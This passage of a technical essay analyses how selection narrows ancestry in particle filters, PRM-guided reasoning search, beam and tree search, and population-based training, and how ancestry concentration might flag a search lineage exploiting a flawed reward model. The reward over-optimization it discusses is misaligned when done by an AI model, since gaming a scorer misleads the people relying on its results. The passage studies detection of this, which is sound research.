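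The difference is greatest when the weights are equal, because each particle then gets exactly one copy and no lineages merge, as Jacob and colleagues point out. The neutral baseline for C is then 1/N at any distance, whereas multinomial resampling of the same population would eventually leave one founder. Brown and colleagues consider permanently equal weights unrealistic for filters. In a program search, though, an evaluator that only checks whether tests pass could give many candidates the same score.

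A value of C from one search therefore can't be judged by another search's baseline. If there is no formula for a selection rule's baseline, running the rule on random scores with the same population size and number of generations would give it.

### What ESS misses

ESS is so common that its flaws matter beyond particle filters. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) estimates that thousands of publications use it. In principle, ESS is the number of samples drawn directly from the target distribution that would give an estimate as accurate as the N weighted samples. That number is usually impossible to calculate, so researchers approximate it with 1/Σ w_i². Elvira and colleagues could not find a complete published derivation of this formula, and the only source they found for its last step was a blog post by one of them.

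The formula uses only the weights, so it ignores where the samples lie and what they will be used to estimate. Its result always falls between 1 and N, although the true value can approach 0 for a useless set of samples and exceed N for a very well chosen one. Resampling makes all the weights equal, so the formula then gives N even if the filter has just copied one particle N times. In that case C, measured one generation back, is 1.

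Elvira and colleagues also tested the formula on normal distributions. When the samples came from a distribution with the wrong mean, the formula overstated the true effective sample size, and the gap grew with the mismatch. It sometimes understated the true value when the distribution was too wide. A low value from the formula therefore doesn't always mean the method is failing, contrary to common belief.

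In another of their examples, the samples come from the target itself, a standard normal distribution, so there is no mismatch and ESS is exactly N. But suppose the aim is to estimate the probability of a value more than 4 away from zero. A set of 1,000 samples contains on average only 0.06 such values, so most sets would give an estimate of zero even though ESS is 1,000. Similarly, a high ESS in a program search gives little information about whether the population contains a rare exploit.

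Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, propose a measure that can detect duplication. They work on adaptive importance sampling, which draws weighted samples from several distributions, called proposals, and moves the proposals toward promising regions. If all the proposals end up in the same region, the weights can still look balanced. Their effective number of proposals is

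ENP = 1 / Σ v_n² ρ_n,

where v_n is the total weight of the samples from proposal n, and ρ_n measures how much they overlap with samples from the other proposals. ρ_n is 1 when there is no overlap and about 5 when five equally weighted proposals coincide.

They tested it on a target with five separate peaks, drawing 500 samples from each proposal and averaging over 30 runs.

| Arrangement of the proposals | ESS as a share of all samples | ENP |
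|---|---|---|
| Five, one on each peak | 0.79 | 5.0 |
| Five, all on the same peak | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| Six, in two groups of three | 0.79 | 2.0 |

ESS hardly changed when four of the five peaks went unexplored. In a second experiment, 50 proposals started on top of one another, and the algorithm relocated 40% of them whenever a diagnostic fell below a threshold. With ENP as the trigger, the search reached 4.9 of the five peaks on average and needed 1.15 relocations. With ESS, it reached 4.75 peaks and needed 22 relocations. Its mean squared error was also nearly five times as large. The comparison depends partly on the thresholds, which Mousavi and Elvira chose separately for the two diagnostics.

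ENP measures similarity between samples, not ancestry, so it could reveal things that C misses, such as unrelated lineages that have arrived at the same exploit. However, it needs a suitable way to measure similarity. Distance works for points on a plane, but two programs can share a flaw even if their code looks quite different.

### Using the tree to preserve diversity

A family tree can substitute for a measure of how similar particles are, since close relatives tend to be alike. *Ancestry Tree Clustering for Particle Filter Diversity Maintenance* (Vallivaara, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses this to stop a filter from settling too early on one answer. The method finds each ancestor that has at least 5% of the current particles as descendants but no child with that many, and groups that ancestor's descendants into a cluster.

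Particles outside the clusters belong to small families, and the method doubles their weights to protect them. Within each cluster, the method rescales the weights so that their total matches the cluster's share of the population, which means particles compete mainly with their relatives. A random 5% of particles compete across cluster boundaries, which gradually shrinks clusters that have reached a dead end.

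The main test simulated a robot in a square environment with four positions that its sensor couldn't tell apart. A run succeeded if the filter kept particles near all four for 500 steps. A second test used phone data from a walk through a University of Edinburgh building, where symmetrical corridors left two plausible routes until near the end. A run in this test succeeded if the final route's average error was below 15 metres. The table gives success rates over 50 runs for the simulation and 20 for the building. The spatial method protects particles in sparsely occupied parts of the map.

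| Test | Particles | Standard filter | Spatial method | Ancestry clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 500 | 0% | 26% | 34% |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 0% | 82% | 96% |
| Simulation | 2,500 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Building | 5,000 | 55% | 40% | 100% |

The four positions in the simulation were equally good, but the standard filter with 1,000 particles still converged prematurely, after 86 steps on average. In the building, it settled on one of two routes more or less by chance, so it succeeded about half the time. Vallivaara and colleagues suspect that the spatial method failed there partly because it grouped particles by position alone and so mixed up those moving in opposite directions along a corridor. Particles with different histories would usually be on different branches of the ancestry tree.

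Protecting lineages can reduce accuracy when there is only one right answer. In a maze with a single correct position, the standard filter's error in successful runs was about 25% lower than that of ancestry clustering. In a program search, the same protection would slow the spread of both exploits and real improvements.

Vallivaara and colleagues also recorded the shape of the trees and suggest that it might be used to detect convergence. Their preliminary data, from one run per environment, suggest that it may not distinguish wrong convergence from correct convergence. The standard filter settled on the correct position in the maze but wrongly lost some of the four positions in the square. Its tree had a similar number of nodes and a similar amount of branching in both environments.

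### Merging under a correct likelihood

Lineages merge even when the scoring is perfect. Koskela and colleagues simulated noisy measurements of a randomly drifting quantity, then ran particle filters using the same model that generated the data, so the likelihood had no flaw to exploit. They used 8,192 particles and 40,960 time steps, and repeated the run 1,000 times for each of four resampling schemes. The lineages merged under all four, and the time to a common ancestor grew in proportion to the number of particles, N, as the theory predicts.

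Statisticians use this merging to measure a filter's Monte Carlo error, the random error that comes from using a limited number of particles. Lee and Whiteley (2015), in *Variance estimation in the particle filter*, record which first-generation particle each particle descends from, and call this its Eve index. They use the indices from a single run to estimate how much the filter's answers would vary between runs.

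The estimate fails once all particles have the same founder, and *Adaptive online variance estimation in particle filters* (2022) reports that it is already inaccurate when only a few founders remain. To avoid this problem, Olsson and Douc (2017), in *Numerically stable online estimation of variance in particle filters*, trace ancestry back only a fixed number of generations. The same choice suits an ancestry alarm. With 64 candidates and multinomial resampling, the baseline for C is 0.16 when ancestry is traced back ten generations and 0.80 when it is traced back 100, so the shorter window leaves C much more room to rise.

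Monte Carlo error is the gap between the filter's answer and the exact answer under the filter's own model. If the model is wrong, the exact answer is wrong too, and more particles only bring the filter closer to that wrong answer. Suppose the robot's sensor reads one metre too long in a corridor, and the likelihood doesn't account for this. Particles one metre from the robot's true position then get the weights that particles at the true position should have had. The weights are the same but attached to different positions, so ESS and the expected value of C don't change. Likewise, in a search, ESS and the expected value of C are the same whether a flawed reward model gives a trick a score of 10 or an accurate one gives that score to a real advance.

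## Step-by-step reasoning: particle filtering, beam search and tree search

A language model usually solves a mathematics problem in steps, so a search can score unfinished solutions, copy the promising ones and drop the rest. The scores come from a process reward model (PRM), which evaluates a solution step by step. The PRM has the same role as the likelihood in estimating a robot's position, but it is learned and makes mistakes. Some experiments have measured those mistakes along with how uneven the weights were and how accurate the answers were. These experiments are the closest evidence on whether concentration accompanies scorer error.

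### Partial solutions as particles

*A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) applies a particle filter to reasoning. Each particle is a partial solution to the same problem. The language model extends every particle one step at a time, and the filter tends to copy the particles that the PRM scores highly.

Puri and colleagues chose sampling because PRMs are imperfect. A search for the single highest-scoring solution is likely to end on one that the PRM overrates, while a filter spreads its particles over many solutions with good scores. They expected a high-scoring partial solution to gain copies but not usually to take over the population. They report that, on two mathematics benchmarks, their filter's accuracy scaled 4 to 16 times faster with computation than that of earlier search methods.

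Whether one partial solution takes over depends partly on how the filter turns scores into weights. If four partial solutions score 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and the weights are proportional to the scores, the weights are nearly even, and the effective sample size (ESS) is 3.9 out of a possible 4. When it uses a PRM, *Keep the Lineages Alive* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) instead weights by the odds, s/(1 − s) for a score of s. The weights are then in the ratio 99 : 9 : 4 : 1.5, and ESS drops to 1.3 with no change in the scorer or its errors.

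An early error can also count many times, depending on how particles are weighted. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which a particle's weight is its new score divided by its previous one. If one partial solution scores 0.9 and another scores 0.6, the first gains an advantage of 1.5 to 1 once, and nothing more if both scores stay the same. Other versions weight particles by their current score at every step. If the scores stay the same in those versions, the advantage compounds to about 58 to 1 over ten steps, as with the inherited trait that doubled a particle's weight.

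### Overconfident scores and uneven weights

Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, compared PRM scores with the real chance of success. They took partial solutions of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for 128 problems from the MATH500 benchmark and used sampling to estimate the probability that the final answer would be correct. The PRM consistently overestimated this probability, and a weaker PRM overestimated it by even more.

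Early scores cause harm when they differ in ways the first few steps can't justify. Overconfidence alone doesn't make the weights uneven. If every score were exactly twice the true chance of success, weights proportional to the scores would be the same as with perfect scores. Giannone and colleagues argue that early scores should be similar, since the opening of a solution gives little information about whether it will succeed. But in their tests on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the variance of the weights rose rapidly within the first 50 steps as a few particles came to dominate. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose with normalized ESS (ESS divided by N).

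Their remedy, entropic particle filtering, flattens the weights when they become too uneven. It acts in the first half of a solution whenever ESS is at most half of N. It divides the logarithms of the weights by a temperature of

(N / ESS) × (1 − t/T),

where t is the current step and T is the total number of steps, and the temperature can't go below 1. If ESS is a quarter of N and the solution is a quarter complete, the temperature is 3. A particle with 27 times another's weight then gets only 3 times its weight.

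The main comparison used Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. One PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, both scored the steps and picked the final answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The AIME figures are averages over populations of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 particles.

| Benchmark | 1.5B, standard filter | 1.5B, entropic filter | 7B, standard filter | 7B, entropic filter |
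|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.75 | 93.75 | 96.20 | 95.80 |
| MATH500 | 60.15 | 66.42 | 70.31 | 71.09 |
| DeepMath | 22.65 | 25.00 | 34.37 | 35.93 |
| OmniMath | 8.59 | 10.15 | 10.15 | 10.93 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.00 | 11.20 | 21.60 | 21.00 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.50 | 7.28 | 19.80 | 25.10 |

The researchers used 128 problems from each of the first four benchmarks, so the smaller model's gain on MATH500 amounts to eight problems. The larger model gained one problem each on MATH500 and OmniMath, and did slightly worse on GSM8K and AIME 2024. The results also depended on solution length. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 26.6% to 38.9% on AIME 2025 with up to 12,000 tokens per answer, but fell from 20.0% to 18.9% with a limit of 4,000.

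The 7B model's gain on AIME 2025 is less certain than it looks. Its scores at the five population sizes were 0.20, 0.23, 0.23, 0.26 and 0.33, but the paper reports the same scores for the 1.7B model on AIME 2024, so one set may be a copying error. The two filters differ in resampling method as well as temperature. The published pseudocode uses multinomial resampling for the standard filter and systematic resampling for the entropic one, and systematic resampling by itself slows the merging of lineages.

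### Other explanations for the correlation

The positive correlation between ESS and accuracy pools runs with different population sizes. Normalized ESS can't be lower than 1/N, which is 0.5 with two particles and about 0.03 with 32. Larger populations also tend to be more accurate. Together these effects would make the correlation negative, so pooling probably didn't create the positive one. A common alarm threshold is still hard to set, because 0.5 is the lowest possible value for two particles but a moderate one for 32.

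Problem difficulty is a more plausible explanation, because it can lower both accuracy and ESS even when the PRM makes no errors. On an easy problem, 16 partial solutions might each have a 90% to 100% chance of success, so their weights would be almost equal and ESS would be close to 16. On a hard problem, one partial solution might have a 30% chance and the other 15 only 1% each, which would give an ESS of 2.2.

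Difficulty does affect other statistics of a set of answers. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) measured the entropy of a model's predictions near the end of its answers, which is high when the model is uncertain about the next token. On problems with unusually high average entropy, the model tended to produce at most two correct answers in the whole set. Ruling out difficulty as the cause of the ESS correlation would require comparing runs on the same problem.

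Golowich and colleagues similarly varied how sharply the weights responded to the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM used in the entropic filtering experiments, on each of ten MATH500 problems. Sharper weights often gave higher accuracy. For a given set of scores, sharper weights also lower the ESS, so this result runs against the pooled correlation. The researchers suspect that sharp weights are better at removing incorrect partial solutions, even if they also lose some kinds of correct solution. Ten problems are too few to settle the matter, but they show that low ESS can accompany higher accuracy.

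The same study compared a filter of 32 particles with best-of-32, running each method 100 times per problem. The filter was at least as accurate on the vast majority of MATH500 problems. Its family tree narrows at each resampling, whereas best-of-n has no family tree. Even with a perfect PRM, filtering can lose good solutions because particles compete whenever it resamples. Golowich and colleagues prove that a filter may therefore need on the order of √H particles to sample solutions of H steps accurately.

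Giannone and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for low ESS, but Ahmadi and colleagues' results in *Keep the Lineages Alive* allow a rough estimate for low lineage counts. They counted how many of 16 initial particles still had descendants at the end of a run. They used Dream-7B and LLaDA-1.5, language models that start from a fully masked answer and fill it in block by block. The filter weighted particles by the model's own confidence, without a PRM.

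With Dream-7B on GSM8K, an average of 1.06 lineages survived. Every run keeps at least one, so at least about 94% of runs ended with exactly one. The final population still contained a correct answer for 78.5% of the problems, which means at least three-quarters of the single-lineage runs contained one. An alarm that treated a single lineage as a sign of failure would therefore usually have been wrong. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, LLaDA-1.5 kept 10.4 of 16 lineages, but the population contained a correct answer for only 55.6% of the problems.

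A collapse can lead to a wrong answer even when the search isn't exploiting the PRM. If the standard filter had been exploiting the PRM, its solutions should have scored higher than the entropic filter's but been less accurate. Giannone and colleagues found that the standard filter's scores were higher early in a solution but lower later. It had settled too soon on solutions that were poor even by the PRM's later scores. The researchers also warn that their method can't correct a PRM that is consistently inaccurate, which is the kind of error an exploit depends on.

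### Keeping more lineages

The standard filters above make all weights equal after resampling, which tends to eliminate particles with low weights. Ahmadi and colleagues' remedy, lineage-preserving sequential Monte Carlo, leaves the weights unequal. Before resampling, the method raises any weight below 1/N of the largest to that level, which gives a lineage with a poor start some chance to recover. During resampling, particles with middling weights pass through unchanged, heavy particles split into copies that share their weight, and light particles survive with a probability proportional to their weight. Afterward, the largest weight is at most 5.8 times the smallest.

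For Dream-7B on GSM8K, this raised the number of surviving lineages from 1.06 to 4.36 and the share of problems with a correct answer in the population from 78.5% to 89.9%. That share rose in all 12 combinations of model, scorer and benchmark, by 1.8 to 25.6 percentage points. Final accuracy rose in 11 of them, although six of the 12 confidence intervals included zero. Preserving lineages made little difference to final accuracy in the four tests where a PRM supplied the weights, changing it by between −1.0 and +1.2 points.

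More surviving lineages did not always help, even when the weights came from the model's own confidence. With LLaDA-1.5 on GSM8K, switching from multinomial to systematic resampling raised the average number of surviving lineages from 5.2 to 6.2, but the share of problems with a correct answer in the population stayed at 90.8%.

*Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loss of lineages in another particle filter that uses no reward model and favours answers to which the language model itself assigns a high probability. Leaving the weights unequal after resampling made a correct answer more likely to be in the final population in 13 of 15 settings. But accuracy sometimes fell when the filter picked its answer at random according to weight, for example from 74.2% to 73.2% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500. The extra lineages that survive have low weights,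 so they are rarely picked this way. A majority vote among distinct solutions usually did better.

Some filters restore diversity by rewriting particles. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) proposes changes to a particle's text after resampling and accepts or rejects them with the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which leaves the filter's target distribution unchanged. Two copies of one parent can then become quite different, but ancestry concentration, C, would still count them as siblings and could overstate their similarity.

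The entropy-based filter in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling* uses no PRM and favours particles whose recent steps have low entropy. To stop one particle from dominating the weights, it standardises the entropy values at each step. If the standardised values are roughly normally distributed, ESS is always about N/e, or 37% of N, however much the particles differ, so it carries almost no information. C could still show whether the same lineage kept being selected.

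### Beam search

Beam search removes the randomness from selection. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes a version that keeps a set of partial solutions, called beams, samples four possible next steps for each, and continues with the highest-scoring candidates. A partial solution that scores 0.91 can therefore survive while one that scores 0.90 is dropped, whereas a particle filter with weights proportional to score would give the first only slightly more copies on average.

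A takeover can therefore be very fast. With 16 beams and four continuations each, a beam whose descendants always score highest will fill four places after one step and all 16 after two. But lineages also merge by chance. Each of the 64 candidates has three siblings among the other 63, so if scores were random, two survivors would share a parent with probability 3/63. The expected value of C, measured 20 steps back, would then be 0.65 with 16 beams and 0.22 with 64.

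Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of beam search over-optimizing a PRM in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. Beam search beat best-of-n when the budget was small, but the advantage shrank and then reversed as the budget grew. On easy problems, a larger budget made beam search less accurate. Some of the high-scoring solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others had only one or two steps. These solutions are closer to exploits than an early wrong step is, because the PRM is rewarding a feature that has no value.

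*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) later found similar limits. It compared repeated independent sampling with search guided by either PRMs or models trained on final outcomes. Guided search did better at small sample sizes, but its advantage had eroded by a sample size of 16. Generating more candidates at each step didn't improve its performance and sometimes reduced it. The decline was worse on difficult problems and on problems unlike those in the training data, where better search would be most useful.

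Giannone and colleagues recorded an apparent decline in beam search accuracy at larger budgets for the 7B model on AIME 2025. Beam search solved 16%, 16%, 26%, 10% and 13% of the problems with budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The drop from 26% to 10% is only about five problems out of 30, and best-of-n also did worse at 16 than at 8. On AIME 2024, beam search with the same model improved from 10% to 23% as the budget grew. The AIME 2025 results fit over-optimization and the AIME 2024 results contradict it, but both exams have too few problems to support a firm conclusion.

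Beam search can narrow to a single first step and give poor results even when the scorer has no errors to exploit. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives an example with exact scores, where a partial solution's score is an average over the ways the language model might continue it. A first step gets a low score if most of its continuations fail, even if it also leads to the best answers. In the example, all the surviving beams share the same first step by the halfway point, unless the beam is enormous. For a solution of 40 steps, even 524,288 beams would be too few to prevent this. The search can then do much worse than sampling in proportion to reward.

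### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search can return to a branch it has explored little. Each round starts at the root (the problem with no solution steps yet) and moves down the tree, choosing a branch at each fork. At the end of the path, the search adds a new partial solution and estimates its value, either by scoring it or by finishing the solution and checking the answer. It then includes the result in the running average of every branch along the path.

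A common rule is to visit the branch with the highest value of

Q_i + c√(ln n / n_i),

where Q_i is the branch's average value, n_i is the number of visits it has had, n is the number of visits to the fork, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for branches with few visits. It shrinks as a branch gets more of them, so weak branches get an occasional visit while most go to the strongest.

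Suppose two root branches have stable average values of 0.7 and 0.5, and c is 1. The weaker branch gets about 84 of the first 1,000 visits and about 173 of the first 10,000, so its share falls from 8% to 2%. If the root branches count as founders and each visit as a descendant, C rises from 0.85 to 0.97. The search should behave this way when the values are right. If errors in the scorer swapped the two values, the branch that is actually worse would get the same large share of the visits, and C would be the same at both points.

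Results on reasoning problems are too sparse to show which case is more common. Giannone and colleagues report that Monte Carlo tree search with the 7B model solved 3, 3 and 4 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at budgets of 16, 32 and 64 calls. With the 1.5B model, it solved 1, 4 and 2 at the same budgets.

Even random errors can make deeper search worse. Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that looking further ahead leads to poorer decisions in some two-player games, an effect called game-tree pathology. In a game without draws where each position allows two moves, a position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position. Suppose that at every depth about 62% of positions are wins for the player to move, and that an evaluator misjudges 10% of the positions at the search's limit, independently of one another. The table shows how often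 the search then misjudges the starting position.

| Moves looked ahead | Chance of misjudging the starting position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 6 | 25% |

Errors build up because both moves from a losing position lead to wins for the opponent, so misjudging either resulting position makes the losing position look like a win. Nau traced the pathology to the assumption that neighbouring positions have independent values. In games such as chess, positions that follow from the same move tend to have similar values, and deeper search usually helps.

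Partial solutions to a problem also resemble each other when they share their first steps, so their true values should be related. There is no opponent, and tree search averages many results, which reduces independent errors. But the scorer's errors may also be related. If a PRM overrates one style of reasoning, it may overrate every solution on a branch that uses it. Extra visits would then make the branch's average more precise without making it more accurate.

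### Checking the favoured branch

Re-scoring the favoured branch with a held-out evaluator can distinguish sound from unsound convergence. For a problem with a known answer, the language model can complete the partial solution many times and a program can check the results. If the PRM gives a partial solution a score of 0.9 but only 8 of 20 completions are correct, the true chance of success is probably between 0.2 and 0.6, so the PRM has clearly overrated it.

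When the answer is unknown, the check needs a proof checker, a person or a second reward model, preferably one trained on different data. Using the same PRM to pick the final answer, as in the entropic filtering experiments, is not an independent check, because a scoring error that helped a line take over can also get that line's answer picked.

A random sample of the discarded partial solutions is also worth finishing. If they succeed as often as the favoured ones, the search converged without improving its chances. Results from Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that some of the discards would succeed. In runs where their method found the right answer, many of the correct lineages had weights so low that multinomial resampling would probably have deleted them.

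Repeating the search with different random seeds tests whether its ancestry became concentrated by chance. If the runs settle on different first steps with similar scores, each choice was probably luck. If they keep settling on the same first step, that step may be better, or the PRM may consistently overrate it. Completing the same number of solutions from that step and from the alternatives, then checking the answers, would help distinguish these two cases.

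## Population-based training: copying the leaders

Population-based training searches over neural networks while they are still learning. It trains several networks in parallel and periodically replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest. Each copy keeps learning, so it can develop a skill or a bad habit that none of its ancestors had.

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the method to tune hyperparameters. These are the settings that control training, such as the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves a network's weights. Each member of the population repeats four steps:

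1. Train for a while with the current hyperparameters.
2. Measure performance, for example the average score over the last ten games.
3. Compare the result with other members' results and, if it is poor enough, copy the weights and hyperparameters of a stronger member.
4. After copying, change the hyperparameters at random, for example by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2.

The paper calls the third step "exploit", a term unrelated here to exploiting flaws in the scorer. The paper tests several rules for this step. Under truncation selection, each member in the bottom 20% copies a random member of the top 20%. Under t-test selection, a member picks another at random and copies it only if the other's recent scores are higher by a statistically significant margin.

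A toy example in the paper shows why copying helps. Two workers try to maximize 1.2 − (a² + b²), starting from a = b = 0.9, but each worker's training objective includes only one of the two variables. Without copying, both stall at about 0.4. If the weaker worker copies the stronger one every four steps, they reach the maximum of 1.2. After the first copy, both workers descend from the same founder, so ancestry concentration, C, stays at 1 even though the search succeeds.

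### One surviving founder

Jaderberg and colleagues drew complete family trees for two larger experiments. One trained generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images, and the other trained agents to play Atari games. In each experiment, every final member descended from a single initial member. The researchers attribute this partly to greedy copying, in which each copy has a single parent, but they point out that large families coexisted for a long time before only one remained.

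To tell whether chance alone would have left one founder, we need a neutral baseline, which is easiest to work out for a smaller population. Suppose 20 members undergo truncation selection, in which the bottom four each copy a random one of the top four, and the ranks are pure noise. After a round, four of the 190 possible pairs of members consist of a copy and its original. The four copies also form six pairs among themselves, each with a 1/4 chance of sharing an original, which adds 1.5 pairs on average. The lineages of two randomly chosen members therefore merge with probability 5.5/190 = 11/380, or about 2.9%, per round.

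The Kingman approximation then gives an average of 2 × (1 − 1/20) × 380/11, or roughly 65 rounds, until one founder remains. This average depends heavily on the copying rule. If a t-test wrongly approved 5% of comparisons between equally good members, there would be about one copy per round instead of four, and the average would rise to 361 rounds.

The GAN experiment had 45 members and about 200 rounds of copying. If truncation selection acted on pure noise, the population would take about 149 rounds on average to descend from a single founder, and nearly 80% of runs would do so within 200 rounds. The single founder in the published tree is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond the copying rule.

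There is also some evidence that the GANs really improved. They were selected using a score from a classifier trained on CIFAR, a collection of small images. To avoid selecting directly on the final measure, the researchers judged the results with a similar score from a classifier trained on the larger ImageNet collection. The selection score rose from 6.39 for the best conventionally tuned network to 6.80, and the ImageNet score rose from 6.45 to 6.89. The gain was therefore not specific to one classifier, although the two scores work in the same way and could share a flaw.

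### Takeover in six rounds

A lasting, inherited advantage narrows the tree much faster than noise does. Suppose one of the 20 members, and every copy of it, always ranks above the rest. In the first round, the four weakest members each copy one of the top four, so on average one of them copies this member and its family grows to two. The family doubles again in the next round, to four, and then fills the top four places. From then on, it gains four members per round.

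The table compares this growth with the neutral baseline. The family's contribution to C is the square of its share of the population.

| Round | Members of the favoured family | Family's contribution to C | Expected C from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
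| 6 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

A takeover can start late by chance, because there is a 32% probability that no other member copies the favoured one in the first round. A takeover takes 6.6 rounds on average, including such delays, and at least five. C measured six rounds back would clearly distinguish a takeover from noise.

Ancestry concentration would not show why the family took over. The calculation uses only ranks, so the family grows at the same rate whether its members are better, have learned to trigger a flaw in the scorer, or lead because of luck that their copies inherit.

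Luck in a single noisy evaluation earns a member about one extra copy, but the copies don't inherit it, so the family then competes on equal terms. If every evaluation uses the same small set of questions, however, a network that happens to suit those questions passes the advantage on to its copies. Luck during training can also last, because an agent that stumbles on a good strategy and learns it has a real advantage. Jaderberg and colleagues consider the rapid spread of agents that explore luckily a benefit, and *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) likewise describes luckier agents replacing unfortunate ones.

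Longer evaluations reduce the noise. In a simulation with 500 networks learning to balance a pole, *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) found that averaging over longer windows made scores more stable and sped up convergence. Delaying copying is another precaution. *IMPALA* (2018), a system for training game-playing agents, allowed no copying for the first 20 million frames because very rapid early adaptation hinders diversity. Neither measure would stop a family that reliably exploits the scorer.

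Retraining a network can help show whether its lasting lead came from luck. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (2019) describes a system that can trace a final network back through its ancestors and repeat its training, including each change of hyperparameters. If a repeat with new random starting weights does much worse, the original probably owed its lead to luck, but a repeat that does equally well could still be exploiting the scorer.

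### Greedy selection and its remedy

A takeover can lead to a poor result even when the scores are accurate. Population-based training copies whichever network is ahead now, even if another would end up better. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) demonstrates this with networks that classify ImageNet photographs. Lowering the learning rate raises accuracy immediately, but good schedules keep the rate high for much of training. Standard population-based training lowered it almost from the start.

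The researchers then trained new networks with the schedules that each method had found. The standard method's schedule gave a test accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 76.6% for a schedule tuned by hand. In the original runs, test accuracy was 4.9 points below validation accuracy with the standard method and about 4.5 points below with the hand-tuned schedule. These gaps are too similar for the difference to be explained by overfitting to the validation images, which were used to decide which networks to copy. The validation score measured a network's current accuracy reasonably well, but current accuracy didn't reliably predict final accuracy.

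The remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the population into a chain of groups. The last group selects on current accuracy as usual. Each earlier group selects for networks that would improve quickly if they switched to the next group's hyperparameters. To test this, a separate network, the evaluator, copies a member's weights and trains with the hyperparameters of the next group's best member. FIRE PBT compares two evaluators from the point where they have similar accuracy, and favours the one that reaches higher accuracy in the same number of further steps. If an evaluator is improving significantly faster than the next group's best member did, that member copies the evaluator's weights.

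With 50 networks, divided into four groups of eight and 18 evaluators, FIRE PBT found a schedule that gave 76.5%, almost the same as the hand-tuned one. Better networks enter the last group from outside, and if they are as good as intended, their copies take over the group. An alarm based only on this group's ancestry would therefore go off even when FIRE PBT was working.

### Selecting on match wins

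Population-based training can also tune the reward itself, as long as selection uses a different measure. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III. Each team tries to bring the other's flag back to its own base, and the team that does so more often wins. A reward for winning came only once per five-minute match, too rarely for the agents to learn anything from it alone.

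Each agent had an internal reward, with its own weight for each of 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Reinforcement learning maximized this reward, but copying depended on match results. An agent that lost too often to another copied the other agent's network weights and internal reward, then occasionally changed parts of that reward by 20%.

This provides an outer check on the internal reward. Suppose an agent's internal reward for picking up the flag is so large that the agent keeps doing so without ever scoring. It would earn a high internal reward but lose matches, and training would soon replace it with a copy of a better player. In the actual experiment, the weight agents put on picking up the flag started large and shrank during training, while the reward for tagging opponents doubled. The final agents were considerably better than strong human players. Agents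 trained with the game's standard points system levelled off below that level of play.

In a population like this, an exploit of the internal reward is unlikely to cause a takeover, because that reward doesn't affect who gets copied. But match wins can have loopholes too. The researchers rotated the indoor maps at random so that agents couldn't find their way by the sky, a shortcut that selection on wins would otherwise have favoured. The agents also played only against members of their own population during training, so a shared weakness could go unexploited.

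Two professional game testers found a weakness in the agents by practising against a pair of them on a single map. After six hours, the testers could win consistently by avoiding the agents' preferred routes. On maps that changed every game, they won only 25% of the time. Jaderberg and colleagues say the method's limitations include greedy selection and the difficulty of keeping the population diverse.

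### Populations of language models

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, training eight copies of a model by reinforcement learning on problems that a program or another model can check. Their copying rule is stricter than truncation selection because validation scores are noisy and frequent replacement reduces diversity. A member can be replaced only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best member by more than 5% of the best member's score and more than the population's standard deviation.

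The population averaged 77.6% on test problems from Enigmata, a set of logic puzzles, compared with 75.4% for eight models that trained independently. When training started from poor hyperparameters, the population averaged 76.4% and the independent models 40.9%. Copying alone, with no changes to the hyperparameters, reached 70.1%.

The first of these runs had 82 replacements. If each one had copied a random current member, all eight members would have descended from a single founder after an average of (8 − 1)², or 49, replacements. The population therefore probably came to descend from very few founders while accuracy on new problems improved, although Xu and colleagues show only the ancestry of the best model.

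The estimate is rough because members can also copy past checkpoints, which may bring back a lost lineage. A past checkpoint is eligible if it scored at least as well as the current best member. A checkpoint that got lucky in a single evaluation can therefore be copied repeatedly until the current best member outscores it. Each validation score on Enigmata comes from 458 answers, so a model that is right 78% of the time could easily score two percentage points too high.

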